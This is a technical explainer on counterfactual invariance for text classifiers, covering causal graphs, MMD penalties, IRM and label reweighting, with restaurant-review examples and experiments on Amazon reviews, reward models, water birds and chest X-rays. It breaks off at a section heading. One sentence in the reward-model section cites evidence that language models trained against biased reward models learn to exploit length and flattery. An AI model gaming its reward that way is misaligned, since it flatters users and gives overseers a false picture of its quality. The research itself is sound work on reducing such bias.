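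The constraint still applies to the writer, so an edited text is only a substitute for X(z′). Raghavan and Bareinboim describe when a substitute is good enough. In one of their examples, auditors suspect that a system for issuing speeding tickets penalises red cars, so they recolour the cars in the footage and see whether the decisions change. This works because the system can learn the colour only from the pixels, but it measures only the direct effect. If other drivers' reactions to a red car make it go faster, the edited footage leaves that out.

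Changing the cuisine in a restaurant review meets the same condition if the cuisine appears only in the words that the editor replaces. Swapping the adjectives in an enthusiastic review does not, because the review's length and detail also reveal the enthusiasm. Even data from experiments of this kind cannot answer every question about individual cases. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) proves that such data cannot determine some counterfactual quantities exactly, although they can narrow the range of possible values.

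## What invariance guarantees when the data distribution changes

People often want an invariant model because they expect the association between cue and label to change. In the restaurant data, cuisine matches sentiment in 95% of reviews only because of how the reviews were collected, and the next batch may show no association. Veitch and colleagues prove two theorems about how invariant predictors perform when the association changes, but both require other things to stay the same.

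### Which changes the theorems cover

Veitch and colleagues call two distributions causally compatible if they have the same causal graph and the same label frequencies, and differ only in the confounder or the selection rule. Each distribution then has the form

P(X, Y, Z) = ∫ P(X, Y, Z | U = u, S = 1) dP̃(u),

where U is the common cause of label and cue, and S = 1 marks the cases that enter the dataset. Only P̃, which says how common each value of U is, and the rule behind S may change. For example, the training data might include only films with at least 100 reviews, while the finished model has to handle every film.

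Either mechanism could reverse the association in the restaurant data. Under selection, the new dataset would keep every review that goes against the original association and one in 19 of the rest. Under confounding, the new reviews would come from cities with mostly Indian restaurants and dissatisfied diners, and from cities with mostly Mexican restaurants and satisfied diners. In both cases, half of the reviews would still be positive.

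Fixing the label frequencies restricts how the confounder's distribution can change. If there were only two kinds of city, one with happier diners than the other, any change in the mix would change the share of positive reviews. The confounder therefore needs at least three values, so that changes in their frequencies can offset one another.

The table shows how two predictors from the first section perform as the match between cuisine and sentiment changes. Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label, so lower is better.

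| Cuisine matches sentiment in | Accuracy: cue-following | Accuracy: invariant | Log loss: best on the training data | Log loss: invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of reviews (training) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 50% (no association) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| 5% (reversed) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.46 | 0.33 |

The best predictor on the training data always predicts the same class as the one that follows the cuisine cue, so the two are equally accurate. Once cuisine is no longer associated with sentiment, the first predictor's log loss is worse than 0.69, the loss from giving every review a probability of 0.5. But the cue-following predictor is more accurate than the invariant one as long as cuisine matches sentiment in more than 90% of reviews, so invariance does not give the best result on every compatible dataset.

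### The best invariant predictor stays the best invariant predictor

Theorem 4.2 of Veitch and colleagues compares invariant predictors only with each other. Take the one with the lowest squared error or cross-entropy (log loss) on the training data. It also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor on every causally compatible dataset, provided that one of these conditions holds:

- **Anticausal graph.** Nothing further is required.
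- **Causal-direction graph with selection but no confounding.** The association must be purely spurious.
- **Causal-direction graph with confounding but no selection.** The association must be purely spurious, and the cue-free text and the confounder must have additive effects on the label.

Under either loss, the best invariant predictor outputs the average label among texts with the same cue-free part. The proof therefore has to show that this average does not change. In an anticausal task, Bayes' rule gives

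P(Y | cue-free part) = P(cue-free part | Y) P(Y) / P(cue-free part).

Neither the confounder nor the selection rule affects how a satisfied reviewer writes, so the first factor on the right stays fixed. The definition of compatibility fixes P(Y), and that factor and P(Y) together determine the denominator. A review containing praise is therefore positive with probability 0.9 in every row of the table. Essentially the same argument applies to the causal-direction case with selection.

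With confounding in the causal direction, the argument fails because conditioning on the label links the cue-free part to the confounder. Additivity solves this by requiring

Y = g(cue-free part) + h(U) + noise.

U is independent of the cue-free part, so the average label for a given cue-free part is g(cue-free part) plus the average of h(U). If the average of h(U) changes, the label frequencies must change too.

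Without additivity, an invariant predictor can fail badly. Suppose half of all reviews are detailed, book buyers find only the detailed ones helpful, and shoe buyers find only the short ones helpful. Book reviews are also more positive, so product type confounds sentiment and helpfulness. On a site where 90% of the reviews are of books, the best invariant rule predicts that detailed reviews are helpful and short ones are not. It is right 90% of the time there, but only 10% of the time on a site where 10% of the reviews are of books. This happens even though the rule never uses sentiment and half of each site's reviews are helpful. No rule based on detail alone could do well on both sites.

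Additivity is a strong assumption for a yes-or-no label. It means that when the product is a book, the probability of a helpful vote rises by the same number of percentage points for every review, however detailed the review is.

In the anticausal case, an invariant predictor's loss stays the same across compatible datasets, a property called risk invariance. In the additive case, its squared error can rise if the label is a number, such as a vote count, and the confounder's effect becomes more variable.

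Anthis and Veitch show that the invariant predictor is optimal in the unbiased population, even compared with predictors that use the cue, if selection on the label created the association and the label frequencies match. The middle row of the table is an example of such a population, because cuisine carries no information about sentiment there.

### When invariance is the best worst-case strategy

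Someone who knows only that the new data will be causally compatible might choose the minimax predictor, which has the best worst-case performance across all compatible datasets. Veitch and colleagues show in Theorem 4.4 that the best invariant predictor is not minimax in general. It is minimax if the conditions of the previous theorem hold, the association is purely spurious, and there is overlap, meaning that any cue value that occurs with one label also occurs with another.

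Overlap makes it possible to construct a dataset on which any predictor that gains accuracy from the cue performs poorly. If a predictor does better on positive reviews of Indian restaurants because it treats "Indian" as a good sign, a new selection rule can favor negative reviews of those restaurants. If the rule keeps only reviews in which the cuisine points to the wrong sentiment, a predictor that follows the cue has zero accuracy. Selection can produce this dataset only if such reviews exist, which overlap guarantees.

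The purely spurious condition matters because an invariant predictor must ignore the shared part of the text, even if that part is useful everywhere. For example, suppose the restaurant reviews have a feature W that is 1 if the reviewer recommends a dish. Satisfied diners always recommend one at an Indian restaurant and do so 90% of the time at a Mexican one, while dissatisfied diners never do. Changing the cuisine therefore changes W for 10% of satisfied diners, so an exactly invariant predictor cannot use W.

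| Cuisine matches sentiment in | Content word only (invariant) | Positive if the review recommends a dish |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of reviews | 90% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 90% | 97.5% |
| 5% | 90% | 95.3% |
| Worst compatible dataset | 90% | 95.0% |

The predictor that uses W does better in every row, even though editing the cue changes 5% of its predictions. Exact invariance is the wrong requirement here for someone who only wants robust predictions.

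Using stable features doesn't guarantee good worst-case performance. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) gives an example with three binary variables in which a predictor that uses a stable feature has a larger squared error than one that always predicts the label's average.

### How much accuracy invariance costs

Even when an association is purely spurious, invariance lowers accuracy on data that resemble the training data, by 5 percentage points in the restaurant example. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) proves for its fairness setting that the extra loss no training method can remove depends entirely on how strongly the label depends on the protected attribute.

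When shifts are small, giving up invariance can improve accuracy. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) studies an outcome with two causes, one of them hidden. A third variable does not affect the outcome but serves as a proxy for the hidden cause. If every source of variation has variance 1, the best linear predictor has a mean squared error of 2 without the proxy and 1.5 with it. Adding noise with variance v to the proxy raises the error of the predictor that uses it to 1.5 + v/4, so the proxy helps as long as v is below 2. When shifts can be arbitrarily strong, predictors that use only causes have the lowest worst-case error.

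Zuo and Wang therefore use unlabelled data from the target to decide which variables to include. This would work in the restaurant example. Content and cuisine agree in 86% of the training reviews, in 50% of reviews without the association, and in 14% when the association reverses. Someone who knew how reliable the content word was could use the agreement rate to estimate the new association without any labels. If the association had reversed, they could predict the opposite of what the cuisine indicated in training and be right 95% of the time. The method doesn't always work, because two shifts can look the same in unlabelled data but require different variables.

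### Invariance across training environments

A better-known approach looks for relationships that stay the same across several training datasets, or environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM; Arjovsky et al., 2019) looks for a representation of the input on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment. Suppose cuisine matches sentiment in 95% of reviews in one environment and 85% in another, while the content word matches in 90% of both. A classifier that uses cuisine can't be optimal in both environments, so IRM should keep only the content word.

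In practice, IRM minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² at w = 1 ],

where Φ is the model's output and Rᵉ is its loss in environment e. The second term measures whether scaling the output up or down would lower the loss in that environment. If so, the output is not yet optimal there, and the model pays a penalty weighted by λ.

IRM and counterfactual invariance need different information. IRM needs environments in which the cue's association with the label varies, but nobody has to identify or record the cue. When Grunenwald and colleagues made the two environments identical, the association no longer varied and IRM reduced to ordinary training. Counterfactual invariance needs only one environment, but someone has to record the cue and know the causal structure. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) narrows this difference by reweighting a single dataset to create artificial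 environments, although one of the method's conditions generally can't be tested.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models with d inputs and a representation of rank r, invariance across d − r + d/r sufficiently varied environments extends to all valid ones. With 100 inputs and rank 50, that is 52 environments. In their experiments, two environments were often enough. They do not prove an equivalent theorem for nonlinear models.

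In the main image test, Colored MNIST, models predict whether a handwritten digit is 5 or higher, with 25% of the labels flipped at random. Color matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) later estimated the worst accuracy of such models on any target compatible with the causal graph. The last column shows this estimate.

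| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% | about 5% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% | about 35% |
| Ordinary training on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% | about 75% |

IRM does much better than ordinary training, but its low worst-case accuracy suggests that it still relies partly on color. The grayscale model is invariant by construction. Removing a cue is rarely that easy with text, because a single cue can affect many words.

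The two approaches also treat anticausal tasks differently. Arjovsky and colleagues allow environments to differ in any way that preserves the label's average given its direct causes. They show that a predictor is invariant across all of these environments only if it uses those causes alone. In an anticausal task, the text contains effects of the label and none of its causes, so an invariant predictor can't use the text at all. Veitch and colleagues cover these tasks by restricting which shifts are allowed.

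IRM can still work on anticausal data if the label frequencies stay fixed. Grunenwald and colleagues used it to predict film genres from plot descriptions containing an artificial cue generated from the label. When they reversed the cue, IRM was 73% accurate, compared with 15% for ordinary training. They kept the classes balanced throughout and warn that the result does not extend to changing class proportions.

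### Changes outside the guarantee

Label frequencies often change. If 95% of restaurant reviews become positive, always predicting "positive" is right 95% of the time, while following the content word is right 90% of the time. Both predictors are invariant, so the best invariant predictor on the training data is no longer the best on the new data. In an anticausal task, anyone who knows the new frequencies can correct for them by adjusting the log-odds, here by adding ln 19 = 2.94. The theorem no longer applies when label frequencies change, but *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) argues that invariance should still help because it removes the features whose relationship with the label varies.

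A clinical example from *DeconDTN-Toolkit* shows how easily a shift can break the theory's assumptions. For the training data, one hospital deliberately collects notes that mention substance abuse. It then returns to its normal mix of patients, while a second hospital stays the same. The association between hospital and label changes, as the theory allows. But unless the share of notes from each hospital also changes to compensate, mentions of substance abuse become rarer overall, which the theory excludes.

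Changes in what words mean are harder to correct. If reviewers start using "sick" as praise, the link between sentiment and content changes, and the invariant predictor uses no other information. If the content word comes to match sentiment in only 70% of reviews, the predictor's accuracy drops to 70%, even if the cue's association with the label stays the same.

The same problem can arise without any word changing its meaning. Suppose "not bad" is high praise in one city and a mild complaint in another. A new mix of cities then changes how often satisfied reviewers use the phrase. The city affects the cue-free text directly, an effect the anticausal graph does not include, so the best invariant predictor can change even if the share of positive reviews stays the same.

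## Penalising dependence on the cue during training

Ordinary training rewards a model for using the cue, so learning an invariant predictor from the same data requires a different training objective. Veitch and colleagues add a penalty that grows as the model's predictions further violate the independence condition that an invariant predictor must satisfy. Training then requires the cue to be recorded for every example, but the trained model needs only the text.

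### Maximum mean discrepancy

The penalty has to measure how far apart two sets of predictions are, such as those for reviews of Indian and Mexican restaurants. Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Take a function h, average it over each set and subtract one average from the other. MMD is the largest difference that any h in a fixed family of smooth functions can produce. A kernel k (a similarity score) defines the family and gives a formula that needs no search:

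MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)],

where a and a′ are independent draws from one set, and b and b′ from the other. If predictions are as similar across the sets as within them, the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, that happens only when the two distributions are identical.

A Gaussian kernel also has a bandwidth, which sets how far apart two predictions must be to count as different. If the bandwidth is much larger than the spread of the predictions, MMD² is roughly the squared difference between the two averages, divided by the squared bandwidth. It is then nearly zero for distributions that have the same average, even if their shapes differ. Veitch and colleagues computed MMD on the logarithms of the predicted probabilities with a bandwidth of 10, which is wide, since the logarithms of 0.9 and 0.1 are only 2.2 apart.

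### The two penalties

For a binary label and a binary cue, the penalties are

marginal = MMD( P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1) )

conditional = MMD( P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 0) ) + MMD( P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 1), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 1) ).

For a predictor that outputs only 0 or 1, squared MMD is proportional to the squared difference between the rates at which it outputs 1 in the two groups being compared. The table gives these squared differences for the restaurant data, summed over the two labels for the conditional penalty.

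| Predictor outputs 1 for | Accuracy | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 90% | 0.52 | 0 |
| Indian restaurants | 95% | 1 | 2 |
| Praise of Indian or complaint about Mexican | 50% | 0 | 1.28 |
| Every review | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Suppose training minimised the error rate plus λ times the conditional figure. A model that followed the cuisine would have a loss of 0.05 + 2λ, and one that followed the content word would have a loss of 0.10, so the second model would have the lower loss once λ exceeded 0.025.

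### The procedure

1. Work out from how the data were collected whether the text influences the label or the label influences the text, and whether confounding or selection links label and cue.
2. Choose the penalty for the independence that the theorem gives for that graph: marginal for confounded causal-direction data, conditional for the other cases it covers.
3. Train on cross-entropy + λ × penalty.
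4. In each batch, group the examples by cue, and also by label for the conditional penalty, and estimate the MMD from the model's current predictions.
5. Repeat with different values of λ and pick one.

The penalty weight λ is hard to choose because accuracy on held-out data from the same source is usually highest with no penalty. Choosing it better requires either edited pairs or data in which the cue's association with the label differs. Veitch and colleagues trained models with λ from 0 to 128 and compared them on both kinds of data.

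MMD is not essential to the method. Adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict the cue from the first model's output, could enforce the same independence.

### The Amazon review experiments

In 2021, Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on BERT, a small language model by current standards, using Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In one experiment, the cue was the suffix they planted on common words. The label was whether the review had four or five stars, and it matched the cue in 30% of the 13,315 training reviews. Swapping the suffixes produced exact counterfactual texts, which are rarely available for real cues.

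This task is anticausal, so the conditional penalty is the one that matches it. It reduced the share of predicted labels that flipped after a swap to 1.4% at best, with little loss of accuracy. The marginal penalty's best figure was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties made predictions stable only by making them much less accurate.

The other experiments used the reviewer's sentiment as the cue in the two tasks described earlier, predicting helpfulness votes (causal-direction, 58,393 training reviews) and the "Clothing" tag (anticausal, 157,616 training reviews). In both tasks, models with a lower value of the matching MMD changed their predicted probabilities less after the adjective swaps. The marginal penalty made the anticausal model more sensitive to the swaps than it was without a penalty.

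They then varied the association between label and sentiment in the test data. The two matched in 30% of training reviews, so a rule that predicted the opposite of the sentiment would have been right 70% of the time in training, but only 20% of the time on test data where they matched in 80% of reviews. The unpenalised models relied on sentiment, and their accuracy fell steeply as the association reversed. On the helpfulness task, the unpenalised model did worse than chance when label and sentiment matched in 80% of reviews. Models trained with the penalty that fits the task's causal structure were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data, but their accuracy fell less as the association changed. The conditional penalty also helped on language inference, another anticausal task.

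### Why the wrong penalty hurts

In anticausal data, a good predictor should output "positive" more often for the cue value that accompanies more positive labels. The marginal penalty forbids this difference, and a model can use the cue to cancel it. If both cuisines in the restaurant data must have equal rates of positive predictions, a classifier can be right at most 54.4% of the time, even if it can choose some outputs at random. One classifier that reaches this limit labels all praise of Mexican restaurants positive, but only 16% of the praise of Indian ones. Changing the cuisine now changes many predictions, in the opposite direction from before. The same mechanism would explain why the marginal penalty increased sensitivity in the Amazon data.

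The conditional penalty fails differently in confounded causal-direction data. In the earlier example of book buyers and helpfulness votes, the predictor that outputs 1 when a review has useful detail or positive sentiment makes no mistakes and has a conditional penalty of zero. The invariant predictor, which uses only the detail, makes mistakes and has a positive penalty. Both terms of the training objective are therefore lower for the predictor that uses sentiment.

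### Where the right penalty can fail

**Noisy proxies.** Suppose 10% of the cuisine labels in the restaurant data are wrong at random. Because 95% of positive reviews are of Indian restaurants, most of the positive reviews recorded as "Mexican" (68%) are really of Indian ones. A predictor that follows the true cuisine then outputs 1 for 99% of positive reviews recorded as Indian and 68% of those recorded as Mexican. The squared difference falls from 1 to 0.10, so the penalty for relying entirely on the cue is a tenth of what it should be. A larger λ can make up for random errors but not systematic ones. If people who like their shoes give two stars for late delivery, a penalty based on stars discourages the model from using complaints about delivery, even though the reviewer's opinion of the shoes did not cause them.

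Small batches may contain too few examples of a group to compute the penalty. Positive reviews of Mexican restaurants make up 2.5% of the restaurant data, so a batch of 1,024, the size Veitch and colleagues used, would contain about 26 of them. A batch of 32 would contain none 44% of the time, and the penalty for the positive label could not then be computed.

Small groups also make strong penalties risky, because in a finite batch even the content-only predictor shows some difference between cuisines by chance. If the penalty is estimated from the rates in each batch of 1,024, that predictor's conditional penalty averages about 0.008, while a constant predictor's is always zero. With the error-rate objective above, the constant predictor would therefore have the lower objective once λ exceeded about 50. A bias-corrected estimate removes this advantage on average, but not the noise. In practice,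 BERT likewise collapsed to a single answer on language inference when the penalty was too high.

A large network can overfit until it matches every training label. Its predictions then hardly vary among training examples with the same label, so the conditional penalty is close to zero however much the network uses the cue. Its mistakes on new reviews can still depend on the cue. Researchers therefore have to measure the MMD on held-out data, as Veitch and colleagues did, and may have to stop training before the fit is perfect.

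### Reward models

Wang and colleagues brought the penalty to reward models in 2025. Their loss for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ to a prompt x is

−ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) + λ Σ MMD( P_m(r), P_m′(r) ),

where the sum runs over pairs of bins of the cue, such as ranges of response length. In their causal graph, the text influences the annotator's choice, and so does the cue directly, because people may favour long answers whatever the length adds. This is a causal-direction graph with a biased label, which leads to the marginal penalty. They also tried applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses, which amounts to the conditional one, but did not derive this from the graph.

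They trained Llama-3 8B with each reward model. To test agreement with the user, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response 80% of the time and to the rejected response 20% of the time. The film-review rows average over three concepts (music, acting and comedy) that they had tied to the sentiment label.

| Measure after training | No penalty | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
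| Prompts where all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase | 92.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |
| Film reviews: size of concept bias | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Film reviews: accuracy when the concept appears | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| Discrimination score (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

The conditional penalty appears to reduce bias the most on film reviews, but its accuracy there is not far above chance, and a model that has learned little will show little bias. A heavier weight does not explain the low accuracy, because the conditional penalty had a weight of 0.3 and the marginal penalty had a weight of 3. The conditional penalty does not always lower accuracy, since it raised accuracy on Yelp reviews to between 97% and 99%.

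For length, Wang and colleagues trained 60 models with different settings of the conditional penalty and compared them with 56 that used an ordinary reward model, most of them with a direct length penalty. The models trained with the conditional penalty achieved better combinations of length and win rate. The researchers used 10 to 30 length bins and batches of 128 pairs, so with 30 bins, each bin had about nine responses per batch on average.

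### Whether the graph fits preference data

Annotators read the responses before choosing, so real preference data do run in the causal direction. The marginal penalty also requires length to be unrelated to everything it does not influence, which is much less plausible. A hard question may need a long answer and specialist knowledge, and a stronger model may write longer and more accurate answers. In either case, a reward that depended on accuracy but not on length would still correlate with length, and the penalty would push it to depend less on accuracy.

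Length can also make an answer better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes part of the correlation between length and reward as irreducible because it reflects real information, although the relation flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. Under strict invariance to length, an answer would get no credit for that information.

The planted phrase does not fit the graph that Wang and colleagues drew. They added it based on which responses were correct, so the label influenced the cue. Of the responses containing the phrase, 80% were correct, so a reward model that scored only correctness would give them higher scores on average. It would fail the marginal test but pass the conditional one. This is a good reason to expect the conditional penalty to do better in this experiment, as it did by a wide margin. The experiment is also narrower than its name suggests, because the user in the prompt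 always proposed the correct answer. It therefore measured a verbal habit rather than a willingness to endorse mistakes.

The choice between penalties matters less when the cue is a property of the prompt, such as the user's age or gender. Each prompt has one preferred and one rejected response, so the label is unrelated to the cue by construction, and a reward model can satisfy both conditions without losing accuracy. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) offers demographic parity and equalised odds, the fairness criteria that match these conditions, as alternative constraints on reward models, along with counterfactual fairness.

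Demir and colleagues point out that the standard preference loss for reward models depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score under one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. But this shift does change an MMD that pools prompts. A model could therefore reduce its length penalty by lowering all its scores for prompts that attract long answers, while still preferring the longer of any two answers to the same prompt.

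### Later tests and successors

Other groups have found the penalty helpful but limited. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, retested it on a reward model built on BERT, varying how strongly the cue predicted the preferred response. The penalty raised worst-case accuracy from 0.47 to 0.54 when the cue was the agreement phrase. When the cue was a concept in shoe reviews, accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.34, still below the 0.49 achieved by random scores. Their own method, CARD, reached 0.63 with the first cue and 0.60 with the second. CARD learns to split the text's representation into a part that is independent of the cue and a part that is not, then trains the reward model on the independent part. Because it requires independence across the whole dataset, it has the same difficulty as the marginal penalty when quality and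 cue are associated.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) takes an information-theoretic approach to the same problem but does not compare it with the MMD penalty, because the penalty's code was not public.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) introduces CausalRM, which does not require anyone to name the cue. It splits the representation in two, predicts the reward from one part and trains the other to carry no information about preferences. The results below compare CausalRM with the MMD penalty. The first two rows are for maths problems, and the third is for dialogue data in which the researchers planted an agreement phrase.

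| Measure | Ordinary | MMD penalty | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new maths datasets | 83.0% | 83.6% | 85.6% |
| Variation of average reward with length | not given | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy with the planted phrase | 59.2% | 67.1% | 70.6% |

The researchers also tested sensitivity by replacing a correct final answer with a wrong one. CausalRM's reward fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary model. The researchers did not report this test for the MMD penalty.

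It is less clear why CausalRM discards the right information. If length predicts preferences in the training data, the loss does not directly separate length from quality. The accompanying theorem solves this by assuming several environments in which the spurious features vary, but the training loss does not use environment labels.

Penalising a single cue can also redirect optimisation towards other biases, as *Reward Bias Substitution* argues. The paper cites evidence that a model trained to exploit either length or flattery also comes to exploit the other more.

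Demir and colleagues apply a penalty while training the language model itself, using pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. If μ and μ′ are the average rewards of the responses to the two prompts, the basic penalty is ½(μ − μ′)². This is half the squared MMD for the linear kernel, k(a, b) = ab, which detects only differences in averages. Because the prompts are otherwise identical, there is no need to choose between a marginal and a conditional version.

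The reward model tended to score identical responses higher when the prompt described a white or male person. Partly because of this bias, ordinary reinforcement learning increased the differences between Qwen3-4B's responses to paired prompts, though it also made the model more helpful. Every penalty tested slowed the growth of these differences, but none prevented it. One penalty, which made the model's next-word probabilities similar under both prompts, did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no benchmarks, but in free text the model inserted short demographic phrases into otherwise similar answers.

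## Removing a shortcut with auxiliary labels and reweighting

Veitch and colleagues add penalties that discourage a model from using the cue, but using the cue still lowers the original loss. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) remove this incentive by weighting the training examples so that the cue no longer predicts the label. They also add a penalty suited to the weighted data.

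### The graph and the ideal distribution

Their setting is the anticausal graph without a shared part. The label Y influences the input X only through a part X\* that the cue Z does not influence. In a photograph of a bird, Y is the kind of bird, Z is the background and X\* is the bird's appearance. It must be possible to recover X\* from X, but it isn't necessary to know how.

Each training example also has an auxiliary label V, which records the value of the cue and often comes from metadata. The training data must include every combination of label and cue that may appear after training.

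The graph does not fit every anticausal task. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, give the example of diagnosing a heart condition from an electrocardiogram, with the patient's age as the cue. The same condition looks very different in a child and an adult, so the signs of disease are not separate from the signs of age.

Makar and colleagues want a model that works on every distribution that differs from the training data only in P(V | Y), with the label frequencies unchanged. A predictor is risk invariant if its expected loss is the same on all of them. The family includes the ideal distribution, P°, in which label and cue are unrelated. The best predictor under P° uses only X\*, and they prove that no risk-invariant predictor has a lower loss anywhere in the family. In the restaurant data, this best predictor is the content-only predictor. The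 problem is to learn it from data in which label and cue are associated.

### Equal risk without equal predictions

Makar and D'Amour split a predictor's risk by label and cue:

R = Σ_y P(y) [ P(V = 0 | y) R₀y + P(V = 1 | y) R₁y ],

where R₀y and R₁y are the average losses for the two cue values among examples with label y. A change in the association between label and cue changes only the proportions in which these losses are mixed. The risk therefore stays constant across the whole family exactly when R₀y = R₁y for each label.

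Risk invariance is a condition on averages, so it is much weaker than counterfactual invariance. The two-word predictor from earlier is equally accurate under any association, although changing the cuisine changes 18% of its predictions. Risk invariance is even weaker than independence from the cue given the label, because it requires only the average loss to match, not the distribution of predictions.

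Risk invariance, the weaker goal, is more practical because anyone with labelled data can estimate the four losses without having to say what a patient's X-ray would have looked like if the patient had been of the other sex. Makar and D'Amour prefer it partly for that reason.

### Weighting the training data

The weight for an example with label y and recorded cue v is

u(y, v) = P(y) P(v) / P(y, v).

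The numerator is how common the combination would be if label and cue were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it is in the training data. The weight is 0.25/0.475 = 0.53 for a positive review of an Indian restaurant and 0.25/0.025 = 10 for a positive review of a Mexican restaurant. After weighting, each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the data, and cuisine carries no information about sentiment. The content word still matches sentiment 90% of the time. With unlimited data, minimising the weighted loss would produce the content-only predictor without any penalty.

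Reweighting makes the estimates noisy when data is limited, because the 5% of reviews whose cuisine contradicts their sentiment carry half the total weight. The effective sample size, (Σu)²/Σu², is a common measure of the information lost. Here it is 19% of the actual sample, so 10,000 weighted reviews give about as much information as 1,900 equally weighted ones. If cuisine matched sentiment in 99% of reviews, it would be 4%. A few unusual reviews of Mexican restaurants can then lead the model to learn a pattern that exists only in the sample.

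A penalty can reduce this noise. Under P°, X\* is independent of the cue, so the right predictor satisfies the marginal condition and the penalty does not exclude it. The full objective is

Σᵢ uᵢ ℓ( h(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + α · MMD²ᵤ( φ(X) | V = 0, φ(X) | V = 1 ),

where φ is the network's internal representation of the input, h is the final classifier, ℓ is the log loss and MMDᵤ is the maximum mean discrepancy computed with the weights.

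Although the marginal penalty is wrong for unweighted anticausal data, it is right after weighting, because the content-only predictor then outputs 1 for half of the reviews of each cuisine.

The weighted penalty is not enough on its own either. A predictor that outputs 1 for praise of an Indian restaurant or a complaint about a Mexican one outputs 1 for half of each weighted group, so its predictions incur no penalty, and only the weighted loss rules it out.

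### What the penalty does to a linear model

Makar and colleagues analyse the penalty for a linear model, which predicts σ(w·x) from input features x and weights w. Let Δ be the average difference in x between the two cue values under P°. If the MMD is at most τ, the part of w that points along Δ has length at most τ/‖Δ‖. The penalty therefore limits how much the model can use the direction in which the cue shifts the input, and the limit is tighter when the shift is larger.

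In the restaurant example, x = (C, Z). Under P°, the content word is equally common for both cuisines, so Δ = (0, 1), and the limit applies only to the weight on cuisine. If τ = 0, that weight must be zero, while the weight on the content word can take any value.

The same calculation shows why the penalty is biased without the weights. In the original data, praise is 72 percentage points more common in reviews of Indian restaurants, so the difference is (0.72, 1), and setting τ = 0 requires 0.72w_C + w_Z = 0. A model that gives praise a positive weight must therefore give "Indian" a negative weight 72% as large. Makar and D'Amour observed this effect in a network trained on chest X-rays with the unweighted penalty, which came to depend on the patient's sex in the opposite direction from an ordinary network.

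Makar and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how easily the model can fit noise. A tight enough penalty lowers this bound, even when the training data contain no association. They also show that, for nonlinear models whose representation is rich enough to determine the label, if the weighted MMD is at most τ, the risk on any distribution in the family exceeds the risk on P° by less than 2τ.

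### Choosing the settings

Because a network can overfit the penalty, Makar and colleagues choose the penalty weight α and the kernel bandwidth in two steps. They first compute the weighted MMD on each of five parts of the validation data and discard any model whose average MMD differs significantly from zero (p < 0.05 in a t-test). They then pick the most accurate of the remaining models.

This procedure needs neither edited pairs nor data with a different association, unlike the tests used to compare penalty weights in the Amazon experiments. But failing to detect a difference with five numbers is weak evidence that there is none.

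### Water birds and chest X-rays

The first experiment used composite photographs of gulls and warblers on water or land backgrounds. Background matched bird type in 90% of the training images, and the researchers varied this percentage in the test images. Across 20 runs with the image network ResNet-50, the full method did best, especially when the test percentage was far from 90%. Among the methods without the MMD penalty, weighting did best. The unweighted penalty produced models that were stable but inaccurate.

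The penalty also helped when bird and background were unrelated in the training data, as the theory predicts. But that result depended on clean backgrounds. Makar and colleagues had removed landscapes in which water was hard to tell from land, and when they put those landscapes back, no method was clearly better on the unrelated data.

In the second experiment, the task was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, and the shortcut was sex. The researchers left out many healthy women, so that 90% of the women in the training data had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random healthy one, averaged over five runs.

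| Method | Association removed | Same association as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting and penalty (full method) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Conditional penalty, no weighting | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Marginal penalty, no weighting | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Weighting alone | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary training | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The full method has the highest score once the association is gone, but its score still falls by 0.10, which suggests that it still relies partly on sex for its predictions. The conditional penalty's score falls by only 0.02, so it would rank first on stability alone.

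The result for ordinary training in the bottom row is hard to trust. Ordinary training should do best on data like the training data, where sex is a useful clue, yet it scores far below weighting alone. Its standard error was 0.06, compared with 0.01 for weighting, so some of its runs probably went badly. In Makar and D'Amour's later X-ray experiments, the ordinary network did score best on data like the training data, and its performance fell fastest as the association changed.

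### Why the conditional penalty did worse

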